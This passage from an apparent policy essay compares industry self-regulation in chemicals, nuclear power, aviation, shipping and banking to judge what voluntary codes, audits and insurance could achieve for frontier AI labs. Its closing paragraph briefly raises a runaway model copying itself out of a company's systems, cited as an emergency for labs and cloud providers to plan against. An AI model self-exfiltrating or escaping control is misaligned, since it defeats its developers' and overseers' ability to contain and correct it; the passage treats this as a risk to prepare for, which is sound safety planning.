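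Members polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that test had little power because few firms joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that the programme didn't speed up its members' progress. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half anyway, and after 1990 it was the non-members that improved faster than before.

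A code without penalties can attract careless companies because it makes them look like careful ones. After an accident, a member can point to the code as proof that it took safety seriously. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", but their data only partly support it. Members were dirtier than nonmembers in 1990, but most had belonged to the trade association before the code existed. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left. Membership was also more common among firms with well-known names and a lot of chemical production, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

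Later studies with longer records found that membership had opposite effects on pollution and accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, about as much as the industry usually cuts in four years. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents, by 2.99 a year per 100 plants (69%) under one method but by only 0.66 under another.

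The larger estimate assumes that official pressure over pollution affected accidents only by pushing firms to join. That is questionable, because a firm under scrutiny might tighten its procedures generally. But even the smaller estimate shows a real benefit. The accident and pollution results probably differ because an explosion destroys a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. Firms therefore had a selfish reason to adopt each other's methods for preventing accidents. By the same logic, a voluntary code for AI labs should do more to protect their model weights than to protect outsiders from misuse.

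From 2005 the programme required every member to get certified by an independent third-party auditor. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which compared 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010, found no statistically significant effect of certification on accidents. An auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without making that system more demanding, and the audits in the White House accord have the same weakness.

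### Aircraft and ships

Each airline also depends on the public's trust in the others. In the 1950s a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, and there were 14 or 15 major accidents a year. By 1991 there were 10 to 20 times as many flights, but the National Commission puts major accidents at four or five a year. The accident rate per flight had fallen by a factor of roughly 30 to 60. These figures cover the whole industry, so they can't show whether the least safe airlines improved most. Better aircraft must also account for some of the gain.

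Part of aviation oversight resembles how AI labs assess their own models. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some of the manufacturers' own engineers approve technical data on its behalf, because they know the aircraft best. The National Commission praised this sharing of expertise. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, later exposed its dangers. Companies have the knowledge a regulator needs, but their employees are under pressure to finish the product.

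In shipping, a port can inspect a foreign ship and hold it until the owner repairs serious defects, even if the country where the ship is registered enforces almost nothing. Regulators in a large market could similarly block the sale of any foreign AI model that fails their tests. That would give developers a reason to improve the models they export, but it would do nothing about models they use only internally or weights that anyone can download.

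### When every bank makes the same safe choice

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It abandoned the programme four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt their mortgage investments. The banks had also made similar bets, so the same shock hit them all at once.

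Even sensible precautions can have this effect. Wolf Wagner's *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (2010) shows that when banks spread their investments more widely, each is less likely to fail, but the banks become more alike, which makes a crisis that brings them all down more likely.

Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of loan. The loss on each kind is independent of the loss on the other and equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A bank fails if it loses more than 80% of what it has lent.

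| How each bank lends | Each bank's chance of failing | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in a different kind of loan | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| Three quarters in a different kind, one quarter in the other | 10.7% | 16% | 5.3% |
| Half in each kind | 8% | 8% | 8% |

A bank that cares only about its own survival will choose half and half, as will a regulator who examines one bank at a time. But the chance that both banks fail is then twice as high as when they specialise. Half and half is still the best of the three arrangements if a double failure costs society less than 4 times as much as a single one. The middle arrangement is best if it costs between 4 and 16 times as much, and complete specialisation is best above 16.

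Nicholas Beale and colleagues called this the regulator's dilemma in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). In their model, banks should still diversify, but each in a different way.

For AI, this argument supports variety in labs' methods but not in how careful they are, and it applies mainly where one working safeguard can protect everybody. The banking case suggests that a regulator who inspected labs separately could push them all toward whichever safety technique looked best, even though each inspection would seem to reduce risk. A rule could avoid this by requiring every lab to reach the same level of protection but letting each choose its technique. The rule would have to specify that level, unlike Responsible Care, which prescribed activities and let companies decide how much to achieve.

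### Which conditions hold for AI developers

King and Lenox attribute the difference between INPO and Responsible Care mainly to enforcement. The NRC, which Rees called INPO's "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could punish a utility that ignored its peers. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from the Tuck School of Business, King adds that successful programmes need clear, impartial evaluation and often use outsiders to check compliance.

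| Condition | Nuclear power | Early Responsible Care | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | By experts from other plants, every two years | By the company itself | Some outside testing, audits promised |
| Punishment | Shutdown, loss of insurance | Expulsion, never used | Fines of up to $1 million under SB 53 |
| Shared losses | Reputation and up to $166 million per reactor | Reputation | Reputation |
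| Number of companies | 26 utilities | 130 to 160 | Five to eight in SB 53's upper tier |
| Competition | Limited by regulation | Ordinary markets | A race for the lead |

AI developers meet the condition about numbers better than the nuclear industry did. They also share a reputation, since a disaster at one lab would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But the chemical industry had that incentive too, and its code was still not effective against pollution.

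Shared insurance could strengthen the incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues for a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, to cover a few major AI developers against catastrophes. Developers are unlikely to set this up voluntarily, so governments would have to require the insurance and stop each company from insuring itself. The author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the nuclear precedent supports the idea. However, a pool as large as the nuclear industry's $16.3 billion could pay for a serious cyberattack but not for a pandemic, and no insurance can compensate anyone for human extinction.

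Inspecting AI labs would also be harder than inspecting nuclear plants. The National Commission doubted that the oil industry could copy INPO wholesale, because oil companies use many different technologies and would hesitate to reveal trade secrets to rivals' engineers. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs. An AI lab's most valuable secrets are the methods an inspector would need to see, and its models change so quickly that inspections every two years would miss several generations. An AI version of INPO would need its own permanent inspectors and continuous access to unreleased models. INPO now monitors plants between visits and concentrates on the weakest.

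Such a body might work better if it kept its grades from the public. INPO shows its grades to the utilities' chief executives and its insurer but doesn't publish them, which makes it easier for plants to be frank. By contrast, outsiders publish grades of AI companies based largely on what the companies reveal.

The race for the lead is a bigger obstacle. A utility lost no customers by lending engineers to a struggling plant in another state. NRC reports that utilities kept sharing safety information even after deregulation brought some of them into competition, so rivalry alone need not end cooperation. But they were competing for continuing electricity sales, and none could win the whole market by getting a few months ahead. A lab that helps a careless rival pass its safety tests may also help it release a stronger model sooner. Helping would be safer if a common rule already limited how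 fast the rival could advance.

Cooperation across borders is fragile even in nuclear power, where American export controls have reduced how much guidance INPO can send to its international counterpart. Such controls would probably also limit any exchange of safety methods between American and Chinese labs, especially where those methods make models more capable.

Finally, the older industries could learn from accidents because they survived them. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing 129 people, the Navy introduced a strict certification system, and it had lost no certified submarine by the time of the National Commission's report. Nuclear plants also had hundreds of emergency shutdowns a year to learn from, nearly all of them harmless.

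The break-ins of 2026 were a somewhat similar case for AI labs, since they exposed a testing error before it caused serious damage. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) doubts that learning from such incidents will be enough. AI failures may be more severe and leave less time to respond, and they are harder to categorize than nuclear incidents. Mengesha therefore proposes that labs, cloud providers and government agencies file plans in advance for a shared list of emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of a company's systems. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It might find, for example, that a lab was counting on a cloud provider to cut off a runaway model when the provider had no plan to do so. This process could not prepare anyone for failures that nobody had anticipated.
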